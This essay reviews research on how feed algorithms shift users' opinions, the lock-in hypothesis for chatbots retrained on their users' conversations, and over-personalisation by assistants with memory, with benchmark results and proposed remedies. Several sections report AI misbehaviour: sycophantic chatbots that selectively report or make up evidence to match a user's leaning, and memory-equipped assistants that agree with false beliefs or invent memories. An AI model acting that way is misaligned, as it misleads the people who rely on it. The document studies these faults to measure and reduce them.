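The researchers define a person's *preference* as the difference between what the person watched and what the automated account watched. But this difference doesn't show where the preference came from. If years of recommendations had given a man his taste for far-right videos, that taste would already be in his history, and the researchers would count it as his own. The study is good evidence that YouTube wasn't pushing these viewers further to the right in early 2023, but, like the switch-off experiments,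 it can't rule out an earlier and lasting effect. The researchers also point out that YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and that nobody can now test the old one.

They also tested whether YouTube's recommendations would adapt when a viewer's habits changed. Some accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. After 30 to 40 more videos, far-right videos had essentially disappeared from the sidebar. The homepage adapted more slowly and still showed a few after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed it further. So YouTube's estimate of a viewer's preferences wasn't locked in, at least in the sidebar. But researchers programmed these accounts to switch, and a real viewer would first have to want something else.

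### Lock-in or learning

On X, the lasting part is a list of accounts that people chose to follow. Daniel can unfollow the campaigner with a click. If he doesn't, he may be glad to have found someone who takes his worries about immigration seriously, or he may have forgotten how the man got into his feed. The data would look the same in either case, and Gauthier and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they were glad of their new follows or changed opinions.

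The shift to the right in users' opinions doesn't show that anything went wrong, since people change their minds when they hear new arguments. A reader who thinks the new opinions are mistaken should ask whether she would object to an equal shift to the left. The lack of any effect on wellbeing is also weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because people can be content with beliefs they picked up by accident.

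There are some reasons to doubt that this was simply learning. The algorithm chose posts that attracted far more likes and comments, and it showed much less news and more entertainment and activism. Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), sees the political shift as a by-product of a system designed to attract attention. An audit a year later found that X's amplification matched users' stated values poorly. A person could still learn something true from such a feed, but its designers weren't selecting posts for that.

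There is less reason to call it lock-in. People who switched the algorithm off saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets, so other views did reach them. Their opinions stayed the same, perhaps because those opinions were settled or because seven weeks of different posts was too short to change them. To tell whether the opinions were their own or came from the algorithm, we would need to know what they thought before they ever used it, and the researchers have no record of that. The researchers asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey, so they don't know what participants thought about these even at the start of the experiment.

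The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that the feed influenced users and weaker evidence that the influence persisted, but it doesn't establish whether anyone was locked in. A follow-up could show participants each account they had started following, remind them where they first saw it, and ask whether they wanted to keep it. The feed may already have changed their views by then, so it would help to also ask them at the start how they would like to find new political voices.

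### A right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that isn't based on profiling, and a chronological feed is the obvious candidate. If the asymmetry holds up, the rule will probably have less effect on existing users' opinions than its supporters might hope, because a user who switches to a chronological feed keeps following the accounts she found through the algorithm.

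Only 24% of the participants were using the chronological feed before the experiment, although X offered it to everyone. Offering it as an option will therefore leave most people on the algorithmic feed. Making it the default for new accounts would do more, because it would reach people before the algorithm could affect whom they follow. Regulators should also be wary of judging the rule by experiments that switch the algorithm off. If such an experiment finds no change, they could conclude that ranking is harmless when its effects have actually persisted after the switch.

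When someone switches to the chronological feed, X could also list the accounts she followed after seeing them in For You and let her keep or drop each one. A platform could instead offer everyone the same list of popular posts, which requires neither profiling nor a list of follows. But that list would reflect what the whole user base reacts to, and it would probably include many posts that people shared in anger.

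The option may still have effects that surveys of individuals miss. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fits a model to five years of retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets and uses it to simulate a chronological feed. When everyone in the simulation used that feed, they spread their attention over more accounts, the audiences of different camps overlapped more, and engagement fell modestly. An experiment that moves a few thousand scattered people to a new feed can't show how the debate would change if everybody moved.

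This is a simulation, and it doesn't show whether anyone changes their mind. It also leaves out the step that matters most in the X experiment, where a user comes across a new activist and becomes a fan. That can't happen in the model because a user can't retweet an account she didn't retweet the month before.

The rule is worth having even if it never changes a vote, because it gives people a right to a feed of what they asked to see, in the order it was posted, and some people want that. But people who want to undo what an algorithm has done to their feed will also have to review the accounts they follow.

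## The lock-in hypothesis for chatbots and their users

The lasting effect of X's algorithm was on which accounts users followed, and users can inspect and edit that list. A chatbot's influence leaves no such list. If a chatbot changes what people think, and its developers train the next version on what those people write, the new version can repeat the changed views back to them, and this may look like independent confirmation. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change even with good evidence.

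### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Daniel wonders how much sleep he loses by watching an hour of late-night videos. He times himself once, gets 20 minutes, and mentions it to a chatbot that has no information about the subject. The developers train the chatbot on his conversation, and it later tells him that an hour of videos means about 20 minutes less sleep. Daniel counts this as a second observation and speaks with the confidence of someone who has two. The developers train the chatbot on that conversation too, and he counts its next answer as a third observation. After three such exchanges, he is as confident as if he had timed himself four times.

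Daniel wrongly assumes that the chatbot got its figure from somewhere other than him, and the developers wrongly assume that what he says doesn't depend on what the chatbot told him.

Qiu and colleagues turn this into a model in which a group of agents, some human and some artificial, estimate an unknown number. At every step each agent makes one new observation with some random error. It also hears what the others currently believe and how confident they are. If we measure confidence in observations, an agent's confidence at each step is

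its own observations so far + the sum over other agents of (trust × that agent's confidence one step earlier)

Its estimate is an average weighted in the same way. A trust of 1 means counting each of the other agent's claimed observations as much as one's own, and a trust of 0.1 means counting ten of them as one of one's own. Trust above 1 means believing the other agent more than oneself.

The *trust matrix* W lists how much each agent trusts each of the others. For one chatbot and two users who never talk to each other, it looks like this:

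| | In the chatbot | In Daniel | In Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's trust | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Daniel's trust | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Ana's trust | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

What happens in the long run depends on the matrix's *spectral radius*, ρ(W), the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It is the factor by which confidence would grow per step, in the long run, if the agents stopped observing and only passed their beliefs around. The theorem has two parts. If ρ(W) is less than 1, every agent's belief converges on the truth with probability 1. If it is greater than 1, the probability that every agent's belief does so is 0. (As printed, the theorem refers to the averages of agents' own observations, which always converge on the truth. The proof concerns their combined beliefs, which is what the argument needs.)

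### A hundred users and one chatbot

For a chatbot with N − 1 users, the condition takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose every user becomes more confident by some amount x. The chatbot adds λ₁x for each of them, or (N − 1)λ₁x altogether. Each user then adds λ₂ times that amount, so x has come back as

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ × x

If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the echo is stronger than the original and grows with every round trip. A round trip takes two steps, so ρ(W) is the square root of this product and exceeds 1 exactly when the product does.

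With 100 users and one chatbot, N is 101, and the product reaches 1 when both kinds of trust are 0.1. The table shows what happens to an extra confidence of 1 near that threshold.

| Trust on both sides | Product | After 10 round trips | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | 45 |

At 0.09, a user ends up nearly six times as confident as her own observations would justify, which is reasonable when 100 people have been observing. At 0.10, beliefs still converge on the truth, but people become overconfident. At 0.11, confidence grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so each new observation soon has almost no effect on beliefs.

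### How false is a locked-in belief?

The theorem doesn't measure how far from the truth the group ends up. Early observations contain random errors that almost never cancel out exactly, so any estimate that stops moving is strictly false, even if it is very close. With 100 users and trust at 0.11, the model's equations imply a final error of about 3% of the typical error in a single observation. If one night's timing is typically off by 20 minutes, Daniel and the others would lock in a figure off by about half a minute.

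The group does this well because, in the model, people's errors are independent and mostly cancel out. Lock-in is much more dangerous when the errors have a common cause, such as a misleading article everyone has read. Qiu and colleagues give geocentrism as an example of a false belief on which a population might converge, but people shared that error because the sun appears to everyone to move. Their theorem is therefore a good explanation of why a group might stop listening to evidence, but a much weaker one of why the group would be badly wrong when it stopped.

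The condition also gives strange results for large services if trust stays fixed. With the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, a trust of 0.00005 on each side would be enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and that a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot simply averages its users, its trust in each one is 1/(N − 1), and the condition becomes

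(N − 1) × 1/(N − 1) × λ₂ = λ₂ > 1

In this second version, lock-in requires people to trust the chatbot more than their own evidence, however many users it has. A reward model is closer to this version, because a response that 80% of raters prefer scores ahead by the same amount whether there are ten raters or ten million.

Users may also discount what a chatbot tells them because they know it learns from people like them. They can check facts elsewhere, and developers can train a model on things that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a proof is valid. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and independent model capabilities, but leave open how strong they are compared with the feedback loop. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, people trusted supportive chatbots more than critical ones, and a chatbot that repeats its users' views will often seem supportive.

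### A hundred simulated debaters

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred agents, all run by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, started with opinions based on posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum. The same model played an authority that read the agents' opinions and stated a view. The agents consulted this authority, updated their opinions, and repeated the cycle for 200 rounds.

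They debated four claims:

- Public discourse has become stupider since 2016.
- Population decline is good for future generations.
- The Supreme Court's Citizens United ruling was the worst thing to happen to American politics.
- Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

A larger model rated each opinion from 0 to 1, with opposite extremes at the two ends. On all four topics, the agents ended up close together near one end, at around 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they began in two camps, with an average of about 0.5, and finished around 0.9.

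The loop may well explain why the agents converged, but their instructions could explain why they converged on an extreme. Qiu and colleagues told the agents that the authority was an expert, limited their opinions to fewer than ten words, and told them to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. Those rules make it hard to reach a moderate position. The agents were also very easy to persuade. One first believed that Ginsburg's pride had ruined her legacy, but after a single consultation it decided that her resilience justified her decision to stay.

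The agents also received no new evidence during the debate, so the simulation can't show whether their shared opinion would have resisted it. Resistance to evidence distinguishes lock-in from ordinary agreement. Qiu and colleagues list testing this resistance among the simulations they would like to run next.

### A year of ChatGPT conversations

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. It covers about 838,000 conversations by 167,000 users over a year in 2023 and 2024, when the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have long since replaced both, but the dataset is unusual because it spans several version changes.

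Qiu and colleagues used language models to list the concepts in each conversation, and grouped 5.4 million of them into a tree with narrow subjects inside broader ones. Their main tests used the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. They then measured the *lineage diversity* of what users wrote:

D = 1 − log(average of T/c) / log(T)

Here T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and c is the number in the smallest cluster that contains both of two concepts drawn at random from the users' messages. If T is 10,000, D is 1 when the smallest shared cluster is always the whole tree, 0.5 when it always has 100 concepts, and 0 when the two concepts are always identical.

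Unlike simpler measures, this one treats "mosque" and "church" as closer than "mosque" and "tax". But it is very sensitive to repetition, so one big news story could have a large effect. Suppose all the concepts are unrelated and only one is repeated, making up a tenth of all mentions. Two random mentions will both be of that concept 1% of the time, which alone lowers D from 1 to 0.5.

To find out whether new models narrowed what people wrote about, Qiu and colleagues examined three dates on which the site switched to a new version. They fitted curves to the diversity before and after each switch and tested whether the slope changed abruptly at that date, a method called a *regression kink design*. Most other influences on users change gradually, so an abrupt change in slope suggests that the switch caused it.

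On the main measure, diversity turned significantly downwards at all three dates. Qiu and colleagues plot these breaks but don't quantify them. A second analysis, which follows the most active 1% of users, gives a better idea of their scale. Each version update was associated with a drop of 0.106 in one measure of topic variety and 0.101 in another, both about a seventh of the standard deviation that remains after accounting for the other factors in the analysis. All six measures they tried showed a drop, but only these two drops were statistically significant. For the main measure, p was 0.07 in this analysis.

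Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell for both. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, one of the alternative measures rose, though not quite significantly. Among light users, diversity also increased with use. They may have been discovering new things to do with the chatbot, or those who found it dull may have left.

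A new version can attract different people, or the same people with different tasks, and either would change the mix of subjects when the version changes. Following the same heavy users controls for the first but not the second. For example, a man who had asked GPT-4 about religion and politics might find the new version better at drafting letters to his council and start using it mainly for that.

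Even if the new versions did narrow what people wrote, that would be evidence for only half of the loop. A model could have this effect because its developers made its answers more uniform, even if it had learned nothing from its users. Evidence for the whole loop would show that ideas popular with users became more common in the next version's answers, and then more common still among users. According to the workshop abstract of *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a loss of diversity in ChatGPT usage data also prompted the hypothesis. Because the same data was then used to test it, a test on data from another service would be more convincing.

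Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. They suggest randomised experiments. AI companies could run these on their own users, and outsiders could run them with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. The most direct version would give one randomly chosen group a model retrained on users' conversations and another group the same model without the retraining.

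### From facts to values

The theorem assumes that everyone is estimating the same number. But Daniel and Carla like different things. They aren't making noisy measurements of how good street fights are, so it is unclear what it would mean for the group to converge on a *false* preference.

The double counting does carry over. If a chatbot talks people into liking beef stew, and the developers then ask those people to choose between recipes, the reward model treats their choices as independent evidence that people like stew. This can lock in a preference even if no one believes anything false.

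What a person would want on reflection is more like a fact, but one that differs from person to person. Suppose Daniel asks a shared chatbot whether he would be happier if he spent his evenings cooking. If its answer is based on feedback from millions of people, he will hear what is true of a typical user. If he agrees, his agreement helps train the next version. People with unusual tastes would be the most likely to become mistaken about themselves.

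Agreement on a value isn't bad in itself. Qiu and colleagues mention slavery and racism as harmful beliefs a population could converge on, but societies have also converged on rejecting slavery, and that was progress. Diversity falls in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by measuring it. It would be more useful to know whether people still respond to good arguments against a shared belief.

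### One shared chatbot or one for each user

Developers could avoid a single feedback loop shared by all users by fitting a separate chatbot to each one, particularly now that assistants can remember past conversations. Qiu and colleagues object that this replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. But in their model, the small chambers are harder to lock in. With one user, N is 2, and the condition for lock-in is λ₁λ₂ > 1. If the user and chatbot trust each other equally, each must trust the other more than itself, whereas with 100 users a trust of just over 0.1 is enough.

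But a personal chatbot may well reach that level, because its trust isn't divided among many users. Its errors would also be larger, since it can't average over a crowd. If trust is 1.1 on both sides, the product is again 1.21, but the locked-in belief is typically off by about 15% of a single observation's error, compared with 3% for the 100 users who share a chatbot. But 100 people with their own chatbots would make 100 different mistakes and might notice this when they talked to each other, while users of a shared chatbot would all agree on the same mistake.

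*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a private loop can go. (Max Kleiman-Weiner also co-wrote the lock-in paper.) In the model, a user who is undecided about whether vaccines are safe tells a chatbot which way she is leaning. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. It reports one of them at random when it is impartial, but when it is sycophantic it reports whatever best supports what she just said, even if it has to make it up. The user reasons perfectly, except that she believes the chatbot is always impartial.

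Each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she is 99% certain once the reports on one side outnumber those on the other by 12. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became 99% certain of a falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half did when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Even when only 10% of its replies were sycophantic, significantly more users became certain of a falsehood than with the impartial chatbot.

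Two obvious remedies reduced the problem but did not solve it. A chatbot that could state only true things still misled some users by choosing which truths to mention. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and reasoned correctly about it, were less vulnerable but not immune.

Sharing one chatbot has a different weakness, which doesn't depend on exaggerated trust. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume that everyone updates their beliefs by averaging, with weights that add up to 1, so beliefs always settle and confidence can't grow without limit. Each person receives one piece of information at the start, then listens to other people and to an AI system trained on a weighted average of the group's beliefs. The researchers examine how close the group's beliefs come to the simple average of the initial information.

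Suppose 80 people start with an estimate of 10 and 20 people start with 20, so the simple average is 12. If 95% of the training text comes from the larger group, the AI's first answer is 10.5. Everyone moves towards it, and their new beliefs train the next version. Giving the smaller group more weight can help, but the right weight depends on who listens to whom, which the developers don't know exactly. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI retrains fast enough, no range of training weights reliably improves on having no AI across the situations they consider. If it retrains slowly enough, some range does.

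They also consider several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic. Local systems improve learning in every situation they study, even with fast retraining, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. Their examples of local systems are newspapers and community websites, which serve many people at once, so the result doesn't support giving everyone a private chatbot. It suggests an option between a single global system and private chatbots, with several systems that learn from different groups and that people can compare.

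### Do people who use chatbots write and think alike?

The evidence of narrowing is strongest for writing. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, described in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), some people could use plot ideas from a language model when they wrote short stories. Readers rated their stories as more creative than those by people without such ideas, but the stories were also more alike.

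*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 100 people wrote essays with or without access to a language model, and a larger comparison of how people and models edit essays. Different models pushed the essays in the same direction. The edited essays were less varied and differed from anything the human writers had produced. Switching to another company's model may therefore restore less variety than one would expect, which matters for the idea of a separate chatbot for each user.

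People's writing can become more alike without their ideas doing so. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made the writing simpler and more uniform but left the core content the same. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) also points out that many studies compare text written entirely by a model with text written entirely by people. Such studies are a poor guide to what people write with a model's help.

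People and models together can also maintain variety. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) describes an experiment in which people, copies of GPT, or a mixture of both passed stories around a network and rewrote them. The GPT-only networks started with the most varied stories, but their variety declined over time, and the mixed networks ended with more varied stories than the GPT-only ones. The reason seems unclear. According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), people supplied the novelty and the AI supplied the continuity, whereas *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) suggests the reverse.

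Experiments so far show little sign that people's views are converging. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares conversations with six language models to deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss policy. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions by 0.31. The conversations with models changed it by only +0.03, which is well within chance. If chatbots were drawing everyone towards one view, the gap should have shrunk, although a few conversations may be too short to show this.

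Chatbots can also give users information they lack, which the simplest version of the loop leaves out. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised replies from a language model shifted their beliefs towards the truth by 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.1 in a control group. Personalisation helped to correct people's beliefs in this study, although critics expect the same kind of personalisation to trap people in their own opinions.

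*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that people trusted a chatbot less when it argued against them, yet changed their opinions more after talking to it. This counts against any model that equates trust with influence. An agreeable chatbot may therefore be better at preserving people's opinions than at changing them. However, in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, moderates seemed the easiest to persuade, while people with more extreme views could become more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them.

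These experiments test how the chatbot influences the person. How the person influences the chatbot depends on what developers use as training data, which they can change. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) argues that groups need to protect people's independent ideas before they start to converge. A developer could apply this by giving more weight to what users write before the chatbot's first reply than to what they write afterwards. Daniel's 20 minutes would then count once, until he started a new conversation and mentioned what the chatbot had told him in the last one.

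## Assistants with memory that personalise too much

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can store details about a user and reuse them in later conversations, so people don't have to repeat themselves. A user who mentions once that they are vegetarian can get suitable recipes from then on. But an assistant can also bring up a detail when it isn't relevant, or after it has stopped being true.

### How a remark becomes part of a prompt

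In spring, Daniel tells his assistant that he has started running and likes music with a heavy beat. In November, he asks for something to listen to while he falls asleep, and the assistant suggests drum and bass. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan et al., 2026) gives a very similar example, in which a stored taste for rhythmic music spoils the response to a request for sleep audio.

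Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlpsBench*, split the assistant's work into four steps and tested models on each. They used 2,500 real conversations from WildChat, the dataset in which Qiu and colleagues looked for lock-in. Daniel's request could have gone wrong at any of the four:

1. *Extraction.* A language model reads the conversation and writes short entries about the user. Daniel's entry reads "likes music with a heavy beat" and leaves out the running. Xiao and colleagues found that models were unreliable at inferring traits people had only implied. A model can also mistake fiction for fact, and put a student's details in the CV of a middle-aged man who once role-played a student.
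2. *Updating.* After a new conversation, the model keeps, changes or adds entries. Daniel gave up running in August but never mentioned it, so the entry stayed as it was. Even the strongest models hit a ceiling on this task.
3. *Retrieval.* Many assistants simply add every entry to every prompt, according to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*. Others pick the entries closest in meaning to the question, and a taste in music is close to a request for something to listen to. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of irrelevant entries grew.
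4. *Use.* The program puts the entries into the prompt as plain text, and the model writes its answer. Nothing in the text shows that Daniel's entry was about running. In the tests, memory systems improved recall, but this didn't guarantee answers that suited the user better.

The underlying model can be the same for every user. The program personalises it for Daniel by inserting a list of sentences before his question. In principle, he could read and correct that list, which he can't do with a feed's estimate of his tastes.

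### Questions that tempt an assistant to overdo it

In January 2026, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, divided over-personalisation into three categories:

- *Irrelevance* means bringing up the user's life when the question doesn't call for it. Some of the test questions are bait. For example, a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover quickly.
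- *Repetition* means using the same memories again and again, so that different questions get nearly the same answer.
- *Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user's false belief, taking the user's side on a moral question regardless of the circumstances, or claiming to remember something the user never said.

The researchers built the test from long conversations involving 20 speakers, treating one speaker in each conversation as the user and the other as the assistant. A language model summarised each user's profile and wrote questions likely to provoke one of the three faults. Reviewers then saw each question with two answers, one written with the user's memories and one without. They put themselves in the user's place and kept the question only if the memories had made the answer inappropriate. They kept 1,700 of the 4,289 candidate questions.

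The researchers tested six models with each of four memory systems and with no memory. A language model scored the answers for irrelevance and sycophancy, and a formula measured the similarity between answers to related questions. Models scored 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without it. The table gives some of the scores for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, where 100 is best. Simple retrieval looks up matching passages, while MemU is more elaborate and organises what it stores.

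| | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance: unrelated questions | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| Irrelevance: bait | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| Sycophancy: false facts | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Sycophancy: moral questions | 83.4 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| Sycophancy: invented memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| Average | 83.1 | 56.0 | 40.5 |

MemU's average is 42.6 points below the score without memory, a relative drop of 42.6/83.1, or 51.3%.

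Some of this drop is built into the test. An assistant that knows nothing about a user can't bring up her hobbies where they're irrelevant, so it scores almost perfectly on that measure. The reviewers had also discarded questions where memory didn't make the answer worse. The results therefore show how badly memory can go wrong, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

Newer models still have the problem. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several in September 2026 on prompts in which most of the stored facts were useful and some were distractors. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, gave at least one fact too much influence in 53.3% of its responses and at least one too little in 35.8%. It used every fact correctly in only 28.4%.

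Hu and colleagues also measured the models' *attention*, the weight a language model gives each earlier word as it writes the next one. After adjusting for length, they found that the memories got more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory systems also supplied entries when none was relevant, because they tend to return the closest matches they have, however distant. The attention figures suggest how memories cause bad answers but don't prove that they do. The comparison with the memory-free models is better evidence of that.

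### Who decides what counts as too much

Feng and colleagues penalise answers that rely too much on a stored preference, as well as answers that leave out one that matters. Their benchmark, RPEval, labels each preference according to whether the answer should ignore it, include it alongside general suggestions, or follow it throughout. Daniel's entry should be ignored. They call the error a *filter bubble* if the assistant offers him only heavy beats, and *redundant information* if it adds some drum and bass to a list of quiet pieces.

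Researchers experienced with chat assistants checked the labels, and initially agreed on about 92% of them. Other people, who judged the cases without seeing the labels, matched the labels 95% of the time, compared with 38% to 66% for the four models tested. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people were correct 86% of the time and the models 6% to 38%. These results don't clearly support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.1, at 12% compared with 28%, but the smallest model scored lowest, at 6%.

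Pulipaka and colleagues test for two errors. *Cross-domain leakage* occurs when a memory from one part of a user's life, such as education, inappropriately affects an answer about another, such as health. The other error is sycophancy caused by stored beliefs. A language model grades each answer from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more is a failure. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. The researchers had used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made several models fail, so the 97% is a failure rate on questions selected for difficulty. People then checked that the combinations were realistic. A further 100 questions require the assistant to use a memory, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring every memory.

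| Benchmark | What counts as an error | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OP-Bench | Irrelevance, repetition or sycophancy | Reviewers playing the user choose the questions; a language model scores irrelevance and sycophancy, and a similarity formula scores repetition |
| RPEval | Giving a preference more or less influence than its label allows | Researchers check the labels; a language model grades full answers |
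| PersistBench | Leakage between domains, sycophancy, or failure to use a helpful memory | People check the cases; a language model grades the answers |

Recommending drum and bass to Daniel would count as an error in RPEval, and his taste for it could serve as bait in OP-Bench. In PersistBench, the recommendation would be leakage if his request were labelled as health and his taste as something else, but not if both were labelled as music. None of the three benchmarks includes a judgement from the person who would get the answer. Some people do fall asleep to drum and bass, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no perfectly objective standard exists.

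### Sorting, filtering and second thoughts

The obvious remedy is to leave out memories that have little to do with the question. A program can convert each text into a list of numbers, calculate how similar the lists are, and drop every memory below a cut-off. Here are some invented similarities to Daniel's request:

| Entry | Similarity | Kept at a cut-off of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Likes music with a heavy beat | 0.62 | Yes |
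| Has to be up at six | 0.31 | No |

The filter keeps the entry that spoils the answer and drops the one that might have led the assistant to suggest a sleep timer. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on PersistBench in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. On average, the filter cut leakage from 56.2% to 24.4% but raised failures to use helpful memories from 23.3% to 71.3%.

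Their own proposal, from August 2026, keeps all the memories and sorts them under headings such as health, finance and family. When a language model could add headings as needed, leakage fell by 8.8 percentage points on average across seven models. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, to 20.7%. Sycophancy barely fell, from 96.5% to around 95%. The prompts contained at most 16 memories, but an assistant in daily use may accumulate hundreds. Headings also wouldn't help Daniel much, because his taste in music and his request for something to listen to could easily fall under the same heading.

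Another approach is to check the retrieved memories before answering. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of doing this, such as telling the model to discard irrelevant memories or condensing the memories into notes. The most effective improved scores on OP-Bench by up to 20.0%, but often reduced the assistant's ability to recall facts it needed, by up to 8.5%. The methods that preserved recall improved OP-Bench scores by no more than 6.7%.

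Feng and colleagues instead ask what the user would have said if he had wanted his usual taste. In their formula, the probability of an intention, given the request and the memories, is proportional to

P(request, given the intention and memories) × P(intention, given the memories)

Going by Daniel's entry alone, the assistant might put the chance that he wants a heavy beat at 70%, and the chance that he wants something quiet at 30%. But people who want a heavy beat rarely ask for something to fall asleep to. If they would phrase it that way 2% of the time, and people who want quiet music 50% of the time, the two products are

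heavy beat: 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014

quiet: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

Quiet music is now more than ten times as likely. The working version, RP-Reasoner, instead ranks the intentions on each factor and adds the ranks, which discards the strength of the evidence. With only these two intentions, each would come first once and second once, so the system would break the tie at random. RP-Reasoner still did much better than the alternatives. On RPEval, it judged all of a user's preferences correctly in 24% of cases, compared with 7% for a prompt that told the model to reason step by step. On failures collected from a large commercial assistant, it did so in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt.

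Training can also teach a model to use memories less, but Cao and colleagues found that common methods reduce one error and increase the other. To avoid this, they remove a memory, measure how the probability of each word in the answer changes, and direct the reward or penalty to the words that depended on that memory. They report a better balance between the two errors in three models.

### Asking the people whose memories they are

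*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a study in which 87 people compiled profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and recent experiences. They then compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked. One answer in each pair was written with their memories and the other without.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
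| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memory gave no clear advantage, and encouraging the model to use it more seemed to make the answers worse. The researchers had selected the questions for which memory changed the answer most, so the results don't represent everyday questions, where memory may make little difference either way.

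Language models were poor judges of what these people wanted. When users had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, but a GPT-5.2 judge chose it 67.2% of the time. This calls for some caution about the benchmarks above, although they ask their judges to look for particular errors rather than pick the better answer.

The researchers then trained a reward model on the users' choices. It takes each user's memories into account but learns one set of weights for everyone, unlike the personal reward models that learn each user's taste separately. The model compares two answers on about a dozen features. It correctly predicted 72.8% of 291 clear choices by people who weren't in its training data, compared with 58.1% for the GPT-5.2 judge and 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memory.

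Much of this success has little to do with memory. The number of headings had the largest weight, and length had the second largest. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of headings multiplied the odds that users preferred an answer by about 1.9 (e^0.646). Without the features that concern memory, such as whether the answer assumes too much about the user, accuracy was still 67.0%, about six points lower. The researchers have not yet used the reward model to train an assistant.

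The choices are also immediate preferences, much like a thumbs up, because participants said which answer they would rather receive before acting on it. An answer that used remembered details about Daniel to assure him he was right about his sister could easily win such a comparison. When ten participants repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68.0% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices can learn when people find a memory intrusive, but not whether using the memory served them well.

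### From one bad answer to a narrow year

One night of drum and bass does Daniel little harm, but it could become lock-in if the memory entry kept shaping what he hears. The way assistants store memories makes this possible. In AlpsBench, for example, an entry has an identifier, a type, a category, the user's statement and a confidence level, but no date, so a taste from last week looks the same as one from three years ago.

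The entry can also lead to choices that seem to confirm it. Suppose Daniel asks for music ten times over the winter, gets ten lists of heavy beats and picks something from each. If the assistant records every choice, its memory will hold eleven entries in favour of heavy beats, although Daniel volunteered only one. This is the double counting described by the lock-in hypothesis, but within one user's memories. Daniel also never hears the piano music he might have preferred, so he never gives the assistant evidence against the entry.

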